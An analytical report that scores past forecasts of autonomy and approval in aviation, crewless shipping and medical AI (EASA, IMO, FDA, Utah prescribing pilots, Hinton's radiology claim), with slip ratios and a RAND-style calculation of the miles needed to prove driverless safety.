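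On 29 December 2025 Brazil's aviation regulator, Anac, announced a special condition for aircraft systems that use neural networks and machine learning. Special conditions set requirements for technology that existing standards do not cover. Anac (2025) linked this one to the certification of Embraer's warning system. EASA approved the system in July 2026, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026).

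This was probably EASA's first approval of machine learning. The evidence is indirect. It comes from the Brazilian rule, and reports of EASA's own decision mention only algorithms. If so, the approval came about six and a half months later than forecast. The slip ratio, counted from February 2020, is 1.09, almost as good as Honda's for its Level 3 car.

If approval by any regulator counts, the event might fall just within 2025. Anac's announcement in the last days of December refers to the system's approval, but Le Journal de l'Aviation dates the Brazilian certification to 2026. EASA's own approval is the fairer test because its chart described what European industry expected.

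The forecast was nearly right, but it covered the least demanding kind of system, software that warns two pilots about a short runway. That is a poor reason to trust the 2035 date, because such software has little bearing on whether a machine can replace one of the pilots.

EASA also gave itself deadlines for guidance on each level of AI.

| Guidance | Date in the 2020 roadmap | What happened |
|---|---|---|
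| Level 1, assistance | 2021 | Published in December 2021 |
| Level 2, working with a human | 2022 | Draft published in February 2023 |
| Level 3, advanced automation | 2024 | Included in a paper published in June 2026 |

The delay grew with the difficulty of the subject, from none to two months to about a year and a half. The guidance is not yet law. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, covering Levels 1 and 2, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt them to each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA had still not responded to the comments on the first proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

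### Cargo flights in the United States

A cargo plane crash would kill fewer people than an airliner crash, which might make cargo the easiest place to start. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a research programme on cargo planes flown by one pilot with help from computers and a remote operator. Pilots' unions opposed the programme, and Congress left it out of the final law. The bill set no date for such flights to begin, so it contained no forecast to score.

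American rules require two pilots on large cargo jets as well as airliners. Companies have legally flown some small cargo planes with one pilot for years, so a forecast of "single-pilot cargo flights" is meaningless unless it specifies the aircraft's size.

In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed that their leaders would regularly review progress on cockpit automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). Three months later the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets, a decision affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

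The FAA acted after fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) on the German news site aero.de. These jets are much smaller and older than the airliners in the European proposals, so their accidents reveal little about a future Airbus. The violations are more relevant because cruise flights with one pilot would also depend on crews following special procedures. In the European simulator, most pilots had trouble keeping to the recovery period after a colleague woke up.

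## Cargo ships without a crew

Companies and regulators have forecast dates for crewless cargo ships since at least 2016. Many of these forecasts use the word "autonomous", which can describe a ship with a full crew, one that someone steers from an office, or one that steers itself.

### Degrees of autonomy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its safety treaties in 2021. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* defines each degree.

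| Degree | Who controls the ship | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
| One | The crew, with software that advises them and runs some functions | Seafarers, ready to take control |
| Two | An operator in another location | Seafarers, able to take control |
| Three | An operator in another location | No seafarers |
| Four | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

The IMO's definition of degree four does not mention the crew, so a ship can make a fully autonomous voyage while seafarers watch from the bridge. A degree-three ship has no crew aboard, but a person ashore still operates it. The forecasts "autonomous by 2025" and "crewless by 2025" could therefore each come true without the other.

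A ship's degree of autonomy can also change during a voyage. Rolls-Royce and its research partners expected a ship to run almost by itself on the open sea and to need close supervision or remote steering elsewhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rolls-Royce* (2016). Kasimatis expects automation to arrive one function at a time in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*. Kasimatis writes for DNV, a Norwegian classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

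### Coastal and international voyages

A country can allow crewless ships in its own waters without waiting for an international agreement. *Autonomous Ships*, a position statement by the international shipping association BIMCO, says that autonomous ships already operate in national and coastal waters, though most are remotely controlled.

A ship trading between countries must satisfy the ports at both ends, which inspect it against shared treaties such as the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. DNV pointed out in 2022 that those treaties generally assume people are aboard. In its review, IMO found rules that require manual operation, alarms on the bridge, and people to fight fires and keep watch. Governments also had to decide what "master", the term for the person in command of a ship, means when nobody is aboard.

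No country can rewrite these treaties alone, so a forecast for ocean-going ships depends partly on how fast more than 170 governments can agree. Individual countries may still add conditions afterwards. In May 2026, one government reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, according to IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*.

### Dates from the industry

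| Source | Event | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce, 2016 | A remote-controlled ship in commercial use | 2020 | Missed by Rolls-Royce |
| Rolls-Royce, 2016 | A remotely operated autonomous vessel in international waters | 2025 | Missed by Rolls-Royce |
| Rolls-Royce, 2016 (text) | Autonomous ocean-going ships a common sight | 2030 | Open |
| Rolls-Royce, 2016 (chart) | An autonomous ocean-going ship with no crew | 2035 | Open |
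| Yara and Kongsberg, 2017 | The Yara Birkeland sailing autonomously | 2020 | Missed |
| Japan's MEGURI 2040 project | Half of the coastal fleet autonomous | 2040 | Open |

In 2016 Rolls-Royce, which made ship equipment as well as aircraft engines, led a research programme on crewless ships with Finnish public funding. The 2020 date comes from the programme's white paper, *Remote and Autonomous Ships* (Jokioinen, Poikonen and colleagues, 2016).

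Rolls-Royce gave the 2020 date with varying confidence. In its brochure *Autonomous ships* (2016), the company "envisages" a remotely operated local vessel by 2020, makes a full-scale commercial demonstrator "subject to funding", and states in small print that nothing in the document is a commitment. Oskar Levander, head of innovation at the company's marine business, flatly predicted a remote-controlled ship in commercial use by the end of the decade, according to CILT(UK)'s *Rolls-Royce publishes vision of the future of remote and autonomous shipping*. Anyone who had heard only Levander would have mistaken the company's target for its best estimate.

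SAE Media's *Rolls-Royce Sets Sail with Autonomous Ship Technology* describes a June 2017 demonstration by Rolls-Royce and the towing company Svitzer, in which a captain steered a large tug around Copenhagen harbour by remote control. This met the capability milestone three and a half years early, but the forecast was for commercial use. Rolls-Royce had not put a remote-controlled ship into regular paid service when it sold its commercial marine business to the Norwegian company Kongsberg in April 2019, after which it could no longer meet its 2025 date itself.

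The brochure's later dates contradict each other. In the text, Rolls-Royce hoped that autonomous ocean-going ships would be a common sight by 2030, but the chart puts such a ship at 2035. Anyone scoring the forecast in the 2030s will have to report a result for each date.

Shortly before the sale, the company became more optimistic. A timeline presented by Rolls-Royce (2019) has four stages and the dates 2018, 2020, 2025 and "202x". If the stages match the dates in order, the company had moved its forecast for the ocean-going ship from 2035 to before 2030. In a note, it described "X" as "subject to regulation". It is hard to fault the company over this forecast, because it gave neither a year nor the regulation that has to come first.

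### The Yara Birkeland

In May 2017 Kongsberg and the fertiliser maker Yara announced an electric container ship, the Yara Birkeland, that would sail autonomously by 2020. It entered service in 2022, so it missed the date even if "autonomously" allows for a crew that supervises the software.

The Yara Birkeland still had three people aboard in spring 2024, according to *New Roadmap from IMO for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Cain and Amani, 2024). Staff at a remote operations centre were to monitor the ship, and the operator planned to move the chief engineer ashore that July, leaving two navigators aboard. This arrangement is closest to degree one on IMO's scale, because the people ashore were monitoring the ship and the people aboard could control it. Two cargo vessels belonging to another Norwegian company, ASKO Maritime, had the same number of crew and the same plan. In 2026 Kasimatis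 still described the Yara Birkeland as operating under human supervision.

If the 2017 announcement meant a ship without a crew, it forecast one in a little over three and a half years. Seven years had passed by spring 2024, so the slip ratio is at least 1.9.

International rules can't explain this delay. The Yara Birkeland sails between ports in southern Norway, so it needed only Norwegian permission. Similarly, the local vessel that Rolls-Royce expected by 2020 could have started in any country willing to allow it.

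### Zhi Fei and the Japanese trials

The Chinese container ship Zhi Fei entered service near Qingdao in 2022. Its crew can steer it, an operator ashore can control it remotely, or its own system can navigate. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits it with the first fully autonomous container voyage from start to finish. The voyage was an achievement in navigation and counts as capability at degree four, but it does not show that nobody was aboard or that the ship now runs without a crew. Judging a forecast of crewless shipping would require separate evidence about who was aboard.

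Japan's programme, MEGURI 2040, is named for its goal of making half of the coastal fleet autonomous by 2040. This is a forecast of scale, the milestone that car forecasters missed by the widest margin. Japan told IMO in 2026 that the programme's second stage involved trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, and that its purpose was to lay the technical, regulatory and operational foundations for commercial use. Four vessels are too few to show whether Japan will reach its goal.

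Some of the industry has changed what it is forecasting. Kei (2026), a vice president at the American classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the focus is moving from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported ones. As with Ford's car, a company could now announce that it had met its date for "autonomous shipping" with a ship quite unlike the one it first described.

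### IMO's code

The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code is voluntary. It covers cargo ships with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of 500 or more, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains. Under the code, every ship must have a human master who remains responsible for it and can intervene, but the master may be ashore.

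According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the code also applies to ships that automate a single function and leave everything else to a crew. The number of ships approved under the code will therefore not equal the number of crewless ships.

The code mostly sets goals and leaves the choice of equipment to the builder. The Maritime Executive, working from a February draft, describes some practical difficulties. A ship must be able to drop and raise its anchor in an emergency with nobody on deck, and a tug must be able to attach a tow line with nobody aboard to catch it. The draft did not yet require a ship to interpret sound signals or radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems cannot do. Even with the code in force, engineers have much left to solve before large ships can sail without a crew.

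IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed its first timetable for the code in April 2022 (IMO, *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 105), 20-29 April 2022*, 2022). It revised the timetable in May 2024, as MarineLink reported, and again in December 2024 (MarineLink, *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*).

| Timetable agreed | Adoption of the voluntary code | Binding code in force | Adoption in May 2026 was | Slip ratio |
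|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Second half of 2024 | 1 January 2028 | 17 months late | 1.5 |
| May 2024 | May 2025 | 1 January 2032 | 12 months late | 2.0 |
| December 2024 | May 2026 | 1 January 2032 | On time | 1.0 |

Each slip is measured from the end of the period named to 22 May 2026, the last day of the session that adopted the code. The committee had also given 2025 as the year the code would take effect, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 106), 2-11 November 2022* (2022). By that measure, the code was six months late.

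### Which timetable to score

The April 2022 timetable is the fairest test of how well IMO can forecast its own work, because the committee was only starting to write the code and had to estimate the whole job. A shipowner deciding that year whether to order an autonomous ship had no other official date to go by.

By December 2024 the working group had finished the chapters on risk assessment, connectivity, and search and rescue. The committee was estimating how long it would take to complete a draft it knew well, and it had just realised it would miss its May 2025 date. If a new date always replaced the old one, an organisation could get a perfect score by revising each deadline shortly before it passed.

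The December timetable still deserves some credit because it gave the correct month 17 months ahead. Judging IMO only by the 2022 date would also give it no reason to publish better dates as it learned more. But a revised forecast was not necessarily better. The May 2024 timetable set adoption only a year ahead, yet the committee replaced that date within seven months, and the code took twice as long as forecast.

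The scorer should therefore keep all three results and record how far along the work was when IMO gave each date. The April 2022 date is the closest comparison for forecasts about a code that nobody has begun to write, and the December 2024 date is the closest for forecasts about finishing a nearly complete draft.

### What happens in 2028

Under the first timetable, a binding code would have come into force in 2028. IMO now plans to start developing the code that year and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030. It would then come into force on 1 January 2032.

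The Maritime Executive wrote in May 2026 that the code was on track to become mandatory "as early as 2028", and IIMS's *IMO passes non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships* repeated the claim. That date is four years too early. The mistake is easy to make because 2028 appears in both timetables.

The binding code was expected to enter into force in about 5.7 years as of April 2022 and in 5.6 years as of May 2026. That is a slide rate of almost exactly 1, meaning the expected date moved back about a year for every year that passed. Several delegations at the May 2026 session called the current dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and said it might need to revisit that target.

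The suggestion of 2036 is consistent with IMO's record. The committee first gave the 2032 date in May 2024, about 7.6 years ahead. Entry into force in 2036 would come 11.6 years after that announcement, a slip ratio of 1.5, the same as for the voluntary code under its first timetable. One earlier case is weak evidence, but the 2032 date resembles that first timetable in that IMO has not started developing the binding code.

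As of 5 December 2026, the committee had not yet held its next meeting, which is scheduled for 14 to 18 December according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). It is due to agree a framework there for an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary code works in practice. The May 2024 timetable had scheduled this framework for the first half of 2026, and the December 2024 timetable moved it to December 2026. At the May 2026 session, the working group ran out of time to discuss a draft.

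The committee therefore has five days, alongside its other business, to meet the next date on its timetable. Missing it would leave less time to collect evidence before drafting starts in 2028. It would not automatically delay the binding code, because, as DNV notes, IMO can adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete. One view at the May session was that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

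## Medical AI: approval and autonomy

Authorisations are easier to count in medicine than in transport because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised. The FDA's authorisations rose from about two a year before 2016 to 335 in 2025, so forecasts of rapid approval were right. Very few of the devices work without a clinician checking what they do, and forecasts that medical AI would replace doctors have mostly been wrong so far.

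### Two routes to market

Most devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device that is or was legally on sale. According to FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, the two need not be identical. The maker compares their intended use, design, performance, safety and other characteristics, and submits its test methods and results. For software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, the main test is often its accuracy on stored images with known diagnoses. The maker does not have to show that patients live longer or recover faster.

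A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can request De Novo review, which requires evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective and that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. This evidence can include clinical trials. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* gives a goal of 150 days for the decision, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. If the data are insufficient, the FDA declines the request and the company cannot sell the device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, a more demanding process that few AI devices have gone through.

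A device that passes De Novo review can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts a stroke team when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the FDA had cleared 85 more submissions in the same category through 510(k) by June 2026. The first authorisation of a new type of device is therefore much harder to forecast than later ones.

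### What the device count measures

Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations between September 1995 and June 2026. About 76 per cent were in radiology, and 96 per cent went through 510(k).

| Period | Authorisations | Average per year | Share in radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2015 | 42 | 2 | 36% |
| 2016 to 2019 | 190 | 48 | 62% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 405 | 135 | 86% |
| 2023 to June 2026 | 977 | 279 | 77% |

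From 2016 to 2025 the annual number grew by about 35 per cent a year, which means it doubled every 2.3 years.

The total overstates the number of products, because a new version of an old device can get its own entry. Aidoc, a company that makes software for sorting urgent scans, has 35 entries for six products. Alshahrani merged the repeats and counted 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are for scanners and other imaging equipment, where the AI typically does jobs such as removing noise from the picture rather than making a diagnosis.

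The list also misses some devices, because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms and adds some devices months after authorising them. Lee and Youn's *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,430 devices up to the end of 2025, as does a separate analysis described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Alshahrani counted 1,433 for the same period in a later copy of the list. These differences are too small to affect the trend.

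Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Three devices had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Clinical performance studies are more common. Alshahrani cites an earlier review that found them for 505 of 903 devices, but such a study can show that software detects a disease without showing that patients are better off.

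### The first autonomous diagnosis

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a test for this damage, through De Novo review. The trade magazine CLP described it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

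A staff member at an ordinary doctor's practice photographs each eye twice. The software then reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, or that the pictures are too poor to use.

The company tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who ran it had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. Specialists graded separate, more detailed photographs of the same patients without seeing the software's results. To pass, the software had to detect at least 85 per cent of the people with the disease and clear at least 82.5 per cent of those without it. It detected 173 of 198, or 87.4 per cent, and cleared 89.5 per cent, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary. These figures exclude 73 people who completed the tests but whose images the specialists could not grade or for whom the software gave no result.

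This was far easier to prove than the safety of a driverless car. Nearly a quarter of the participants had the disease, and specialists could check each result against photographs taken at the same visit. A trial of 900 people was enough, and the FDA took three months to decide. A driverless fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers.

The device works independently only within narrow limits. The FDA authorised it for one disease, one camera model, and adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage. Doctors are still supposed to review the result and refer patients who need treatment, but nobody has to check the image. The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the reading, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement.

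The FDA has since cleared at least two more autonomous eye tests, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, according to *Novel Approaches for Early Detection of Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence*. Other companies have been much slower to follow IDx-DR than they were to follow the stroke software. By June 2026 the FDA's whole list had only ten entries for eye devices of any kind, compared with the 85 later clearances for software that alerts a doctor.

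### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for its software ChestLink, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. ChestLink writes the report on a chest X-ray by itself if it finds nothing wrong, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist.

In a study published in 2023, Danish researchers tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It flagged 99.1 per cent of the abnormal images. That sensitivity required flagging most of the normal ones too, so it would have reported only 120 of 429 by itself, or 7.8 per cent of all the X-rays in the study. The share would probably be higher in general practice, where more patients have healthy lungs. Even so, a forecast of "autonomous X-ray reporting by 2022" would have been correct about authorisation, but radiologists would still have had to report more than nine-tenths of these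 images.

### Prescribing in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA did with eye tests by letting AI decide on treatment. The state can waive some of its own rules for a supervised trial. In December 2025 it started one with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. About 190 drugs are eligible, and a human doctor must have written the first prescription. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that painkillers, injections and drugs for attention deficit disorder are excluded.

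On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a first prescription for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The pilot lasts a year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two more additions, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

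Doctors check fewer decisions as each pilot goes on. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describe the stages for Doctronic, and Bruce (2026) describes those for Nolla in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
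|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | The company checks 10 per cent of cases | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
| 3 | Random checks | A physician checks a weekly sample |

Nolla's patients can skip the doctor's visit from the start, but a doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, and the AI prescribes by itself only from the 101st patient. A forecaster who had predicted "AI prescribing without a doctor" for October 2026 would have had the correct date for the authorisation, but would have been too early in expecting the AI to prescribe without a doctor's approval.

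Each of Nolla's first two stages ends after a set number of patients, so the company cannot miss a date, and slow recruitment prolongs the close supervision. But the numbers are small. By the same reasoning as for fatal crashes, if doctors found no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. For Doctronic's first 250 it could be 1.2 per cent, which would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. The later samples therefore matter more than the first stage for finding rare mistakes.

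Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, Fierce Healthcare reports. The state was nevertheless adding pilots six months later.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

The best-known medical AI forecast with a specific timeline came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He also said hospitals should stop training radiologists.

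If "do better than radiologists" means doing better at one task, Hinton was right with nearly two years to spare. In January 2020 Google researchers reported that their system had read mammograms more accurately than all six radiologists in a comparison. In a later clinical trial in Sweden with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support, in which a radiologist still looked at every woman's images, found 29 per cent more cancers than ordinary screening and cut the reading work by 44 per cent.

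It could also mean reading the full range of scans that a radiologist sees. That had not happened by late 2021. In September 2025, Radiology's Last Exam tested radiologists, trainees and general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model 30 per cent. Two months later a newer model scored 51 per cent, higher than the trainees. Models have improved a great deal in the year or so since, so these results cannot settle whether Hinton's ten-year date was met.

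The ten-year date was missed under a stricter test, which counts only authorised products. In late November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). That status speeds up the review but does not allow the software to be sold, and a radiologist must still finish each draft.

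Hinton's advice on training was wrong. In 2025 Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and that radiologists' average pay had risen to $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify in radiology, so if programmes had stopped recruiting in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in about 2022, while demand was still growing.

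Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of his forecast of what AI could do. But a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needed a forecast of jobs, which also depend on radiologists' other work. They choose which scans to do, compare them with a patient's history, perform procedures and advise other doctors.

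### Dates for the British health service

The Topol Review, led by the American cardiologist Eric Topol and published in February 2019, advised the National Health Service (NHS) in England on how technology would change its staff's work. Its timetable is a chart of ten technologies, including automated reading of medical images, with coloured arrows running from 2020 to 2040. The colours show how strongly each technology was expected to affect the workforce.

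The chart gives years but does not specify what should happen by then. A radiographer whose scanner now removes noise automatically has been "affected", and so has one whose job has gone, so almost any outcome would fit. The review also forecast that 90 per cent of NHS jobs would need some digital skills within 20 years, by 2039. That forecast is more specific, but it is not about autonomy, and it could come true if nearly all staff had to use electronic records.

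A later NHS forecast is easier to score. In 2023 NHS England set out to introduce AI for chest scans and X-rays in 66 hospital trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, and expected to finish the contracts by the end of that year. Researchers at University College London found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts were due, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the software on patients. The products were already legal to sell, so the entire delay came after authorisation.

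### The FDA's plan to certify companies

In 2017 the FDA started a pilot to see whether it could certify software makers instead of reviewing each product. A company that showed it built and monitored software well could then bring products to market with a lighter review, or with no review if the products were low-risk. The agency chose nine companies for the pilot, including Apple, Samsung and Roche.

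The FDA aimed to have the first full version of its working model ready by the end of 2018, and published it a week late, on 7 January 2019. That deadline applied only to the document. The FDA gave no firm date for opening the programme to every company, and never opened it. In September 2022 it closed the pilot and concluded that it could not run such a programme without a change in the law. This obstacle had been visible since October 2018, when three US senators questioned the FDA's legal authority.

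| Source | Event | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists at one reading task | 2021 | Met, by January 2020 |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better at the full range of scans | 2021, possibly 2026 | Missed for 2021, not shown for 2026 |
| Topol Review, 2019 | Ten technologies affecting NHS staff | 2020 to 2040 | Too vague to score |
| Topol Review, 2019 | 90 per cent of NHS jobs needing digital skills | 2039 | Open |
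| NHS England, 2023 | Contracts for chest software | End of 2023 | Missed, by four to ten months |
| FDA, 2018 | First version of the certification model | End of 2018 | Missed, by a week |
| FDA, 2017 | Certification open to all companies | No date | Abandoned in 2022 |

The table is short because medical regulators rarely forecast deployment. The FDA has given no date by which it expects software to diagnose or treat patients without a clinician. Its record on autonomy therefore cannot be compared with that of Britain's transport ministers or the European aviation regulator, who named years. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and asked for comments on how to assess and monitor them (FDA (2026)). The European Union set dates for its rules on high-risk AI, which cover many medical devices, but has since delayed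 them.

### Use after approval

American insurance claims give some idea of how much doctors use the software once it is legal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the records of about 16 million privately insured adults for AI services with their own billing codes. From 2018 to 2023, doctors billed for 14,133 uses on 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Three-quarters of the uses were of a single service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, and the other services together accounted for about 3,600.

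These figures understate the total use of medical AI because they leave out AI built into scanners and software that a hospital runs without billing for it separately. They also stop in 2023, and use was growing fast. It rose from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, or about 83 per cent a year, well above the growth in authorisations, though from a tiny base.

Autonomous eye screening has spread slowly too. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, a figure that comes from the software's maker. But a clinic can own the software and seldom use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that fewer than 5 per cent of diabetic patients in an American analysis covering 2019 to 2023 had an AI eye test.

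Part of the reason is that autonomous eye screening did not get its own billing code until 2021, three years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. A forecast of how many patients will have such a test has to allow for the time insurers take to start paying after the FDA's decision.

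## How to tell why a date was missed

A city waiting for driverless taxis needs to know whether the software or the permits are causing the delay, because it may be able to finish the permits but not the software. Five questions cover the usual causes of a missed date.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Could the system do the task? | Regular service under the forecast conditions, by this system or a rival's |
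| Could its safety be shown? | Enough miles, flights or patients to compare with human performance, in data that outsiders can check |
| Were the rules written? | The law on the forecast date, and whether anyone with a working system was waiting for it to change |
| Was permission available but unused? | Unused permits, running costs, orders, insurers' payments |
| Was the date ever an honest estimate? | Internal forecasts, small print, statements to regulators, what the speaker stood to gain |

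The answers should describe conditions on the forecast date, because the obstacle can change later. At the end of 2021, Britain's target date for fully self-driving cars, no such car was ready for British streets and no law would have allowed one to carry the public. Britain would have missed the target even if one of these obstacles had been removed. By 2026, such cars were operating in American cities, and the service planned for London was waiting for permits.

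### Could the system do the task?

Companies and officials tend to blame each other. Agrawal and colleagues report that many people in the car industry saw regulation as the largest barrier to mass deployment, while Britain's transport department blamed the technology for its missed target. Regular service is better evidence than either side's account. Even an honest demonstration, like that of the remote-controlled tug in Copenhagen, is weaker evidence because it covers one place on one day.

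A rival's launch can help show why a company missed its date. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the year Musk had forecast for Tesla's. Arizona's law applied to both companies, so Tesla most likely had nothing to launch there because its own system was not ready.

A forecast should be judged on the task it named. In 2017 Musk predicted Level 5 autonomy for 2019. In 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a car able to drive in any conditions without ever needing a human would never exist. Waymo's later success in chosen cities is not evidence against Krafcik's view.

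### Could its safety be shown?

A system may work well for years before anyone can prove it is safe enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how long that proof would take for cars. They start with a fleet that has not yet had a fatal crash.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile, and *R* = 1 − *F* the chance of driving that mile without one. The chance of driving *n* miles in a row without a death is *R*ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the death rate is no worse than *F*, the fleet must drive far enough for this chance to fall to 1 − *C*:

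*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which makes *F* 0.0000000109. For 95 per cent confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996. When *F* is this small, ln(*R*) is almost exactly −*F*:

*n* = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

The figure of 300 million miles used earlier comes from rounding the death rate down to one.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so by the same formula the fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles, which would take about two months. A regulator who accepts evidence on injuries could approve a car more than a decade before one who insists on evidence about deaths.

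These distances are lower limits because they assume a perfect record. With one death the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million. If the fleet were as deadly as human drivers, measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would be expected.

At its 2026 pace, Waymo passed 275 million driverless miles in July of that year, after nearly six years of public service. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that no company could collect this evidence before launching.

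The question of deaths is still open after 275 million miles. In August a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A strict count of deaths in crashes involving driverless cars would include him, even though another car hit him first. The national death rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets in places with little snow. Waymo advises against using a national average and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

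The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed comparison over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. A study of 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were nearly as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment.

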